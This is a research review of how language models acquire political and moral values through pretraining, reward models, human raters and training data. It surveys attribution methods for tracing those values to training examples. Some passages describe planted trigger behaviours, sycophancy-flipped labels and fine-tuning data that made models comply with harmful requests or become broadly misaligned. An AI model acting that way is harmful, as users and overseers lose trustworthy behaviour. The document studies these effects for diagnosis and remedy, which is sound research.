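Exhaustive token search covers only one-token answers, but people who ask about immigration get several paragraphs. A reward model that gives the word "freedom" a high score on its own may not give one to an essay that argues for freedom. Christian and colleagues (2025) used a different search to find longer high-scoring replies. Those replies showed some of the same tendencies, but many were ungrammatical strings with emojis, and the researchers did not formally test whether the patterns carried over. The evidence also covers just three model families, one of them only in a follow-up experiment.

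The controlled runs started from chat models, so the reward models could have inherited something from Google's and Meta's post-training rather than from pretraining. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models started from two different chat models, both built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, and found that skills strengthened in post-training appeared to carry over. The evidence that the preference for agency or communion predates post-training comes from the word probabilities of one pair of base models. It is convincing for that pair, but it can't show which part of pretraining was responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in architecture and training procedure as well as in training text.

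The largest gap in the evidence is that Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these rewards. They expect the difference to carry over to chat models because it appears among the top-scoring tokens, which reward training pushes towards. That is reasonable, but a moderate difference in word rankings could easily disappear in a policy that already has strong tendencies.

In their experiment on honesty and kindness, Murthy and colleagues trained policies from different base models but used the same reward model, ArmoRM, in every PPO run. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3. This shared judge might explain why PPO, unlike DPO, brought the policies to a similar point on one measure. Some other difference between the two methods might also explain it, and the policies didn't converge on the other measures.

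*RewardBench 2* trained one policy with PPO on 17 reward models and measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting point than the policy, even for reward models that scored well on the benchmark. In the missing experiment, a judge with a different base could therefore change a model's stances partly by training it badly. The result also gives developers a practical reason to build the judge and the policy from the same model.

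### What this means for blaming raters

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, by Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024), found that three existing reward models scored left-leaning statements higher. According to *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, the researchers suspected that the bias came from the human labels the models had learned from. So they trained new reward models on labels that were meant to contain no opinions.

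The researchers used four datasets of true and false statements, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They removed the little political content they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They then trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia to score true statements above false ones, and used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, that GPT-3.5 had written.

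The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but the lean was to the right on taxes and the death penalty. The regression estimates imply that the left lean on immigration was a little under half as large as on unions.

Raters' political opinions are a poor explanation for this, because the labels recorded only what was true. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether style could explain the lean, for instance if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that counted short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, but showed no clear relationship to the results on the other three datasets. Pretraining may already have linked truth with certain political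 positions. The researchers also couldn't entirely rule out that GPT-3.5's test statements differed in tone as well as politics.

Christian and colleagues note that the 2024 work did not establish where reward models' political lean comes from, and they present pretraining as the answer. Their experiments support that explanation for agency and communion. For politics it is still a plausible guess, because neither paper compared the political lean of reward models trained on the same data from different base models.

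Reward models may not lean left in every sense. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans, and the best match was with Southerners with less formal education. The seven included UltraRM, one of the three that preferred left-leaning statements. But this method converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a reward model that uses a narrow range of scores appears to spread its opinions almost evenly. Like the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, it will then look most like the most divided group. That might explain why groups with strong political views matched poorly, and why the ranking of groups was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67) while the closeness of the match varied a lot.

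Raters' choices still affect what a reward model prefers, since more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But in most pairs in the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues measured, the two answers express similar values, so more of the reward model's political preferences probably come from its base model. A company can check this by looking at pairs in which one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it. If its raters split evenly on those pairs but the reward model consistently favours support, recruiting different raters is unlikely to be the best remedy.

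### What a judge swap then measures

In the log-odds equation for the ideal case, the difference in reward between supporting and opposing immigration can now be divided into two parts:

tuned log-odds = L + β (D + kJ)

L is the policy's log-odds before reward training. D is the preference for support that the judge learned from raters' comparisons, and J is the preference already in the judge's base model. The factor k is the share of J that remains after the judge's training, close to 1 after very little training and 0 if the comparisons erase J. Adding D and kJ is an approximation, since the same comparisons can affect two base models differently, as *Patterning in Practice* found.

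Suppose a policy starts at 50% support, so L is 0, and β is 1. Two judges learned from the same raters, so D = 0.5 for both. Each judge also keeps half of its starting model's preference, which was J = 0.6 for judge A and J = −0.2 for judge B. The reward difference is then 0.8 under judge A, which moves the policy to 69% support, and 0.4 under judge B, which moves it to 60%.

All nine points of that gap come from the judges' starting models. The raters' contribution alone would have raised support from 50% to 62%, but it is the same in both runs, so the swap doesn't measure it.

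| What changes | What the difference in log-odds measures |
|---|---|
| The judge's base, with the same comparisons | β × k × the difference in J |
| The comparisons, with the same judge's base | β × the difference in D, if k stays the same |
| One off-the-shelf judge for another | Both of these together |
| The base of both policy and judge | The change in L, plus β × k × the change in J |

Most practical swaps are of the third kind. Outsiders can't separate D from J when the judge is a model such as Qwen3 32B, whose base model and training data are private.

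In the last row, a single lean in the pretraining text can affect the policy twice, through its base model and through the judge. Suppose a developer builds both the policy and the judge from a base model that supports immigration 60% of the time, or log-odds of 0.405. The raters have no preference, so D is 0. If the judge's reward difference is also 0.405 and β is 1, the policy ends at log-odds of 0.81, or 69% support. A neutral judge would leave support at 60%, so the developer could correctly attribute the extra nine points to the judge, even though they come from the same pretraining text as the original lean.

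## Swapping the human raters

A developer can also keep the judge's base model and recruit different raters. Any change in the trained model's stance must then come through the raters' comparisons. A popular explanation of political lean assumes that this effect is large:

1. The raters come from particular social groups.
2. After training on their choices, the model answers like those groups.
3. So the raters passed their views on to the model.

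*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF and that the raters differ from the general population, but it adds that the exact cause "remains unclear".

### Who the raters are

The first premise is true. Of the 40 or so contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, 19 replied to a voluntary OpenAI survey. About 22% of these respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 68% of the raters Anthropic hired for an early assistant were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. These figures don't show how the raters vote. Community Alignment, a newer public dataset, records its raters' politics, and 75% of them place themselves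 in the centre or on the left.

OpenAI also screened its raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers. The raters may therefore have passed on some of the researchers' judgement to the model.

OpenAI also checked how much its results depended on the particular raters it had hired. It split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. Individual taste apparently mattered little, but all five groups came from the same screened pool, so we can't infer what a very different pool would have chosen.

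### Whether the model resembles them

The second premise is weaker. Santurkar and colleagues found that RLHF models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, but few of the InstructGPT raters OpenAI surveyed were American. The study compared the models only with US groups, so it can't show whether they resemble young contractors in Manila or Dhaka.

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-3 models with American, Korean and anonymous online participants on a questionnaire about moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. DaVinci3, which researchers believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was further from the human groups than the earlier versions. This is the opposite of what the argument would lead us to expect, but it is only mild evidence that DaVinci3's values moved away from people's, because the model may just have answered more decisively.

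### What the raters had a chance to express

Raters can pass on a political view only if their choices depend on it. In InstructGPT's comparison data, annotators marked about 8% of prompts as asking for opinionated content and 1% as asking for a moral judgement. Even when the topic is political, the two answers often express almost the same values. Many comparisons also involve no human rater. UltraFeedback consists of AI ratings, and Phan and colleagues trained a model to be politically balanced using only Gemini's scores. Some labels attributed to humans may also come from models, since *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people doing this kind of work increasingly use chatbots to do it.

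*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding what a preference dataset rewards. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair are secular, for example, the dataset can't show whether raters prefer secular answers to traditional ones.

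Their method has three steps. First, they convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then use a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. Second, a language model describes each feature in words. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length. The features captured only about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. They also correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them.

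The table gives some results from four of the seven datasets they examined.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 |
| PRISM | Neutral tone, no partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
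| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

PRISM's raters disliked answers that took a firm side, but less than they disliked answers that declined to engage. Training on their choices would probably produce a model that discusses abortion at length and stays neutral, even if every rater had strong views on it.

The sustainability result contradicts the third premise more directly. Most Community Alignment raters are centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For instance, when someone asked what to wear to a formal event, the raters passed over an answer that recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize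 environmental arguments in general, including in answers about climate policy, and so push a model away from the raters' politics.

How a dataset's creators generate the answers also matters. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content. If models trained on the two datasets ended up with different politics, researchers would need to check the answers the raters chose from before attributing the difference to the raters.

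In Community Alignment, raters' political affiliation was associated with how they responded to five features: sustainability, spiritual or cultural reflections, community ties, technology and food. Movva and colleagues don't report which side liked which. None of the five is a position on an issue like immigration or taxes, but that may only be because few pairs of responses differed on such positions. Individual raters disagreed most about formatting. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

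*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to read the pairs and propose written principles that would explain the choices. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 28 of its 50 principles predicted the raters' choices, against 43 of the 50 features from their method. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the dislike of sustainability. Its principles tend to be broader, which makes them easier to read but less useful for finding a narrow political effect.

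### Training on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full rater swap. Its raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (whether the answer recognises and considers the user's emotions). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers.

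The researchers then divided the ratings by the rater's gender, politics or ethnicity, with equal numbers in each group. They used DPO to train separate copies of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each group's feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer anywhere from 0 to 1 for toxicity and either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
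|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

On average, liberal feedback produced about five more emotionally aware answers per 100 than conservative feedback did. All three differences are statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues report that they were consistent across the seven models.

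Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness didn't differ significantly in toxicity. However, in a separate experiment with all raters combined, training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness did (0.083). The two qualities are therefore linked in the models, and a small difference between rater groups in one could easily have affected the other without reaching significance.

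Nobody measured the models' political opinions. They may well have changed, because the researchers produced some candidate answers by telling a model to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. If liberal raters gave those answers low marks for emotional awareness, their feedback would also have taught the model to avoid sounding Republican.

Conservative and Black raters gave higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White raters, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower. Generous marking can't explain this, because DPO uses only which of two answers a rater scored higher. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, but GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may also be closer to that of liberal and White raters. If so, the experiment still shows that the feedback changed the models, but not that one group's feedback made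 them more emotionally aware by a neutral standard.

Testing seven models also doesn't show that other raters from the same groups would have had the same effect. Only 138 of the participants were Black, and all seven models learned from the same people's ratings. Each person rated five random answers, so the groups' models also learned from partly different answers. A useful control would be to split the White raters at random into two groups and measure how much their models differ.

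How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the rater's gender. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, whereas training on the majority verdict for each answer cut it by 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. A company that replaces its raters and changes how it combines their ratings at the same time could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

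### Views, instructions and consistency

Replacing one group of raters with another can change a model because the new raters have different views, work under different instructions, or answer more or less consistently. Only the first explanation fits the popular argument that a model's values come from its raters' values.

Rater instructions can affect a model's value profile even if the raters stay the same. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspects that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. A model that hedges about immigration counts as neutral, whatever its raters think about immigration. In 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*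 reported no known public research on the effects of rater instructions. The nearest evidence comes from AI judges, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rewriting the rules had a modest effect on sycophancy.

Consistency matters because random errors weaken the training signal. Suppose two groups both prefer the pro-immigration answer in 80% of pairs, but the second group is careless and reverses 20% of its choices at random. Its recorded preference is then

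0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A reward model learns a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 from the first group and log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 from the second. In ideal reward training with β = 1, a policy that starts at 50% support ends at 80% with the first group and 68% with the second. The two groups have the same opinions, even though the 12-point gap looks like a difference in opinion.

Human raters disagree a lot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives, so liberal feedback may have had a stronger effect partly because it was more consistent. But Black raters agreed with each other more than White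 raters did (0.44 against 0.35), and women and men were equal at 0.38, so consistency can't be the full explanation. These figures are also for toxicity ratings, whereas two of the three comparisons of the feedback's effects used emotional awareness.

Raters' errors can also be biased in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. If rested raters choose the more cautious answer 50% of the time and exhausted ones 70% of the time, and each group supplies half of the labels, the dataset will record 60%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring the figure back to 50%. The effect of stress on ratings is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the public evidence of strain comes mostly from moderators of harmful content, not from people who compare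 chatbot answers.

### A test on political values

A political version of this experiment would need liberals and conservatives to label the same pairs of answers, which would differ in stance but be similar in length and quality. Reversing every label on pairs like these had a large effect in Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs, but liberals and conservatives would disagree on only some of the pairs. Counting those pairs before training would give a first idea of how much swapping the raters could matter.

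To separate the effect of the raters' views from that of their instructions, both groups should label the pairs under two sets of instructions, for example one that rewards balance and one that mentions only helpfulness. Each rater should also relabel some pairs a few weeks later to measure consistency. If one group is more consistent, the researchers can randomly reverse some of its labels until the groups are equally consistent, then check whether the models still differ.

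The outcome should be a full value profile, scored independently of the models. If rater groups shift political answers by only about five points, as they did for emotional awareness, 250 answers from each model won't be enough, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points near 50% support. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 independent answers per model.

The same raters should also label a large sample of ordinary pairs, because pairs chosen for their political differences will overstate the effect of a swap in normal training. Ordinary pairs would also show whether raters' apolitical tastes can shift a model's politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on right-coded data about music moved a left-libertarian model into the right-wing authoritarian quadrant of the Political Compass. But in *Generalization to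 Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, models trained to prefer coastal teams and models trained to prefer Southern teams both shifted politically and usually ended up similar to each other. The study should therefore mainly compare the models trained on the two groups' labels with each other, rather than with the starting model.

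## Tracing values to individual training examples

Swapping the raters changes thousands of comparisons at once, so even a clear result doesn't show which of them mattered. A developer whose model has become more supportive of immigration may want to find the particular documents, demonstrations or comparisons responsible, so it can read them and remove or correct them. Researchers call this search training data attribution.

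### Leave-one-out influence

The counterfactual definition of a cause applies directly to a single example: train the model again without it and compare. Write θ for the finished model's weights and θ₋z for the weights after training without example z. Let f be a number that measures the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability of a pro-immigration answer minus that of an anti-immigration answer. The leave-one-out influence of z is

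f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

A negative result means that the example had made the model more supportive. Measuring this for 100,000 examples would take 100,000 more training runs, so researchers estimate it from the finished model. Zhu and Cangelosi review the standard method, the influence function, which works out how fast f changes as z gets slightly more weight in training:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example, which is high when the model gives the example's text a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement larger in directions where the curve is shallower, because moving the weights that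 way raises the average loss less. ∇f converts the movement of the weights into a change in stance. Removing one of n examples changes that example's weight in the average loss by −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out influence is −I(z)/n.

In a toy example, the model is one number, θ, which is its stance on immigration from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support). Of its three training demonstrations, A and B support immigration (y = 1) and C opposes it (y = −1). If the loss on each is ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average stance, 1/3. The Hessian H is 1 and the measured value f is θ itself, so the influence I(z) is y − θ, which is 2/3 for A and B and −4/3 for C.

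| Removed | Stance after retraining | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| B | 0 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| C | 1 | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| A and B | −1 | −1.33 | −0.44 |

The estimates for single examples have the right sign and order but are a third too small, an error that becomes negligible in large datasets. The last row shows a more worrying error. Removing A and B together changes the stance by twice the sum of the two separate changes, because each demonstration partly makes up for the loss of the other. This can also happen in a large dataset if a large share of the examples teach the same stance.

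### Cheaper approximations

H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so computing it in full is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, which it rarely does. A method called EK-FAC approximates H one layer at a time.

Gradient-similarity methods are simpler. TracIn takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the target behaviour's gradient at several checkpoints, then adds up the results. If the two gradients line up, a training step on the example also changes the behaviour. GAS, a variant, divides by the gradients' lengths so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. TRAK compresses the gradients and then corrects for what they have in common.

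All these scores depend on the choice of f. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test question. An article full of words like "visa" and "border" might score highly on an immigration question whichever side it takes. The definition of f above should reduce this problem because it uses the difference between two answers on the same topic.

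### Influence on preference data

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reward models. Each training example d is a comparison, and its loss is the negative log of the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. In place of f, the paper uses the reward model's total loss on a separate validation set of comparisons. A positive influence means giving d more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the validation set.

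The scores depend on which answers the validation set ranks higher. Suppose every validation pair ranks a balanced answer on immigration above a supportive one. Training comparisons that teach the reward model to favour supportive answers will then count as harmful. If the validation rankings were reversed, the same comparisons would count as helpful. Someone therefore has to decide what the reward model should prefer before the method can identify the comparisons that taught it the wrong preferences.

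Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could identify flipped labels among 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another, then trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. With a validation set labelled to favour concise answers, a flipped pair had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. For sycophancy the figure was 71%, and chance would give 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which picked the more helpful answer in each pair, caught fewer of the flipped pairs at the same rate of false alarms.

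The method also found labelling errors that were already in the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores to be mislabelled, against 13 in a random sample of 100. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. These experiments concern length and sycophancy, and Min and colleagues measured the effect on the reward model, not on a policy trained with it.

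### Why online reinforcement learning is harder

In PPO and GRPO, the policy writes its own training answers, so removing one early answer would also change which answers come later.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define influence with this in mind: remove one answer from one training step, replay everything afterwards, including the sampling of new answers, and compare the final policies. Their estimate follows Δ, the change in the weights that the removal causes, from step to step:

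new Δ = A × (current Δ) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

A carries the change through later training steps. B adds the effect of sampling different answers, but only from the next round on, when the policy generates new ones.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the estimate mainly on simulated robots. For two of the robots, they removed sets of training samples, retrained for two rounds and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Dropping B left the correlations almost unchanged, which suggests that the sampling effect is small. But two rounds give the effect little time to build up, and correlations near 0.2 are weak. They accept that sampling could matter more in other settings. One such setting could be training in which a judge gradually changes how often a policy takes sides on immigration.

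They also used the scores to filter data while training GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older language model, to write less toxic text. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as in standard training. The scores can evidently help improve training even when they predict individual effects poorly.

### A planted cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test for attribution methods in which the cause of a behaviour is known. The behaviour is answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal taught a small Qwen model this response with ten demonstrations, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing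 the same number of random answers had no effect. A good attribution method should therefore identify the rewarded answers.

The training steps that the methods ranked highest contained the rewarded answers more than four times as often as chance would predict. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, and matched or beat the best method on two of three random seeds. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with tied scores, and the bonus broke many ties, so large gradients marked the steps where the model was learning, regardless of what it learned.

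Nautiyal then tried to pick out individual answers, using new ones from a saved checkpoint. The last two columns show how often each method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it (chance is 0.50), after adjusting for each answer's fluency as measured by the model.

| Seed | Final rate of the behaviour | Gradient direction (GAS) | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.73 |
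| 1 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Which method does better changes from seed to seed. The first seed 1 result, 0.62, would have looked like a success by itself. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the same checkpoint, it fell to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The only consistent result was that the gradient from the word "QZXBT" itself pointed towards the target on all three seeds, provided the target came from real answers that contained the word. Over a whole answer, the gradients from the other words masked this signal. The result is little help with political values, since a stance on immigration is rarely expressed in one word.

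### Attribution with internal probes

Another approach compares activations instead of gradients, which takes less compute. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied an unintended flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

To trace a change in a model's behaviour to its training data, one study took 150 prompts that showed the change and ran the earlier checkpoint on the answers from before and after it. The study subtracted the activations for the old answers from those for the new ones and averaged the differences to get a direction for the behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred one's, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched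 that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

Then they changed the data and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

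Removing the top 30,000 pairs worked better than removing the same number chosen by a gradient method or by an AI judge. Scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods. Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model, which provides much stronger evidence than a ranking. The coarsest change, removing four source models, had the largest effect.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From* applies the method to a different flaw in Olmo 3. In the highest-ranked pair, the preferred response complied, as expected, but in the lowest-ranked pair it refused. The paper points out that every behaviour has a most influential example, and that no such ranking explains why the examples at the top outweighed those at the bottom.

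### Values spread over many examples

Tracing behavior to individual training examples has so far had successes with length, sycophancy, toxicity and harmful compliance. There is less evidence on political and moral values, and it is less encouraging.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's moral values to particular documents. *Small edits, large models* (2026), by Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, examines 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of animal-welfare volunteers. Three methods, including fine-tuning with and without the edits, indicated that the edits influenced models on the topics they covered but not on unrelated ones.

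The approach failed to isolate the effect of a single feature of a passage. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature, such as whether they made confident or tentative claims. As they expanded the dataset from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the influence estimates for individual passages shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign. Two passages that differ in only a few words have nearly identical gradients, so noise hid the difference.

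They had more success with groups of examples. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 passages with the feature and another on 100 without it, then measured how strongly each copy preferred pro-welfare answers to alternatives that used almost the same vocabulary. The preference was stronger in copies trained on confident claims, moral vocabulary or emotional words than in their counterparts, and weaker in the copy trained on hedged passages. An earlier test without matched vocabulary had mostly measured whether the model had learned words like "cruelty".

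Rosser and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test on political values in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 of its demonstrations and picked seven behaviours that became more common, including a liberal lean, answers friendly to the Chinese government, and setting out both sides. They ranked the demonstrations with EK-FAC, activations, a probe and an AI judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For almost every behaviour except refusal, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing demonstrations at random.

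The methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to remove half of the data.

| How the removed half was chosen | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Activations | 6.1% |
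| Probe | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 0.0% |

Most of the methods can find the cause of a value when it comes from a few examples, but the liberal lean probably doesn't come from a few of these demonstrations. It also appeared after training only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned an assistant's character, including its political lean, from the chat-like text in its second pretraining stage, and that nearly any assistant training brings it out. Alternatively, every demonstration might contribute a little. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* reports that 1% of a dataset predicts value changes about as well as the whole dataset, which suggests that values are spread widely through the data but doesn't show which explanation is right.

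A significant weakness of the experiment is that only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Some of the apparent change in values may therefore have been the model learning to answer at all, which any demonstrations could teach.

A planted political bias should be easier to trace than an ordinary chat model's lean. *f-INE* (2025), which estimates influence while allowing for randomness in training, uses a test case in which 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden make a model more negative about him. Tracing a planted bias like that wouldn't show that a method can explain an ordinary model's lean.

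### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Even when a method picks relevant examples, deleting them may not have the predicted effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the demonstrations for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected demonstrations or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers while keeping the prompts had strong effects in both directions, larger than the effects of rewriting random demonstrations.

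They repeated the experiment on safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B. The table gives the model's safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.84.

| Change to the demonstrations | Those predicted to strengthen refusal | Random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Weight doubled | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.42 | 0.63 |

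Deleting the demonstrations that supposedly taught refusal did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them to comply halved the score. Influence scores therefore seem better at finding examples where new answers would change a model than at showing what the original answers taught it. A large effect from rewriting isn't evidence that the original demonstrations caused the behaviour, because the rewritten answers teach something new.

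Rewriting demonstrations doesn't always work either. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from every demonstration, the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Removing bold didn't train the model to avoid it, whereas Luo and colleagues supplied answers that showed the opposite behaviour. Luo and colleagues haven't tried political values, and they say their method suits behaviours with a clear opposite. A developer could rewrite selected demonstrations about immigration from supportive to balanced and, for comparison, do the same with an equal number chosen at random. If the model became more balanced, the developer would have a usable remedy but still wouldn't know where the original lean came from.

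## Why shared origins make the sources hard to separate

A model's original lean is hard to trace partly because its possible sources aren't independent. The judge was trained on much the same web pages as the model it scores. Older chatbots generated many of the demonstrations, and their text now appears in pretraining corpora too. If a model's answers favor immigration, and so do its corpus, judge and demonstrations, any of the three could explain the lean.

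### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first can change the second. For a typical chat model, the main arrows are:

- Web text → the model's own base model, the judge's base model, and older chatbots
- Older chatbots → newer web text, late pretraining data, demonstrations and preference pairs
- Raters → older chatbots and reward models
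- Base model, demonstrations, preference pairs and judge → the finished model

A judge and a policy may agree just because they learned from the same web text. Any other common ancestor in the diagram can create agreement in the same way.

### Judges that resemble the models they score

The pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared have very similar political stances (an average correlation of 0.96), and reward models keep some of the values of the language models they start from. A judge from another company may therefore have the same lean.

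Models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects them.

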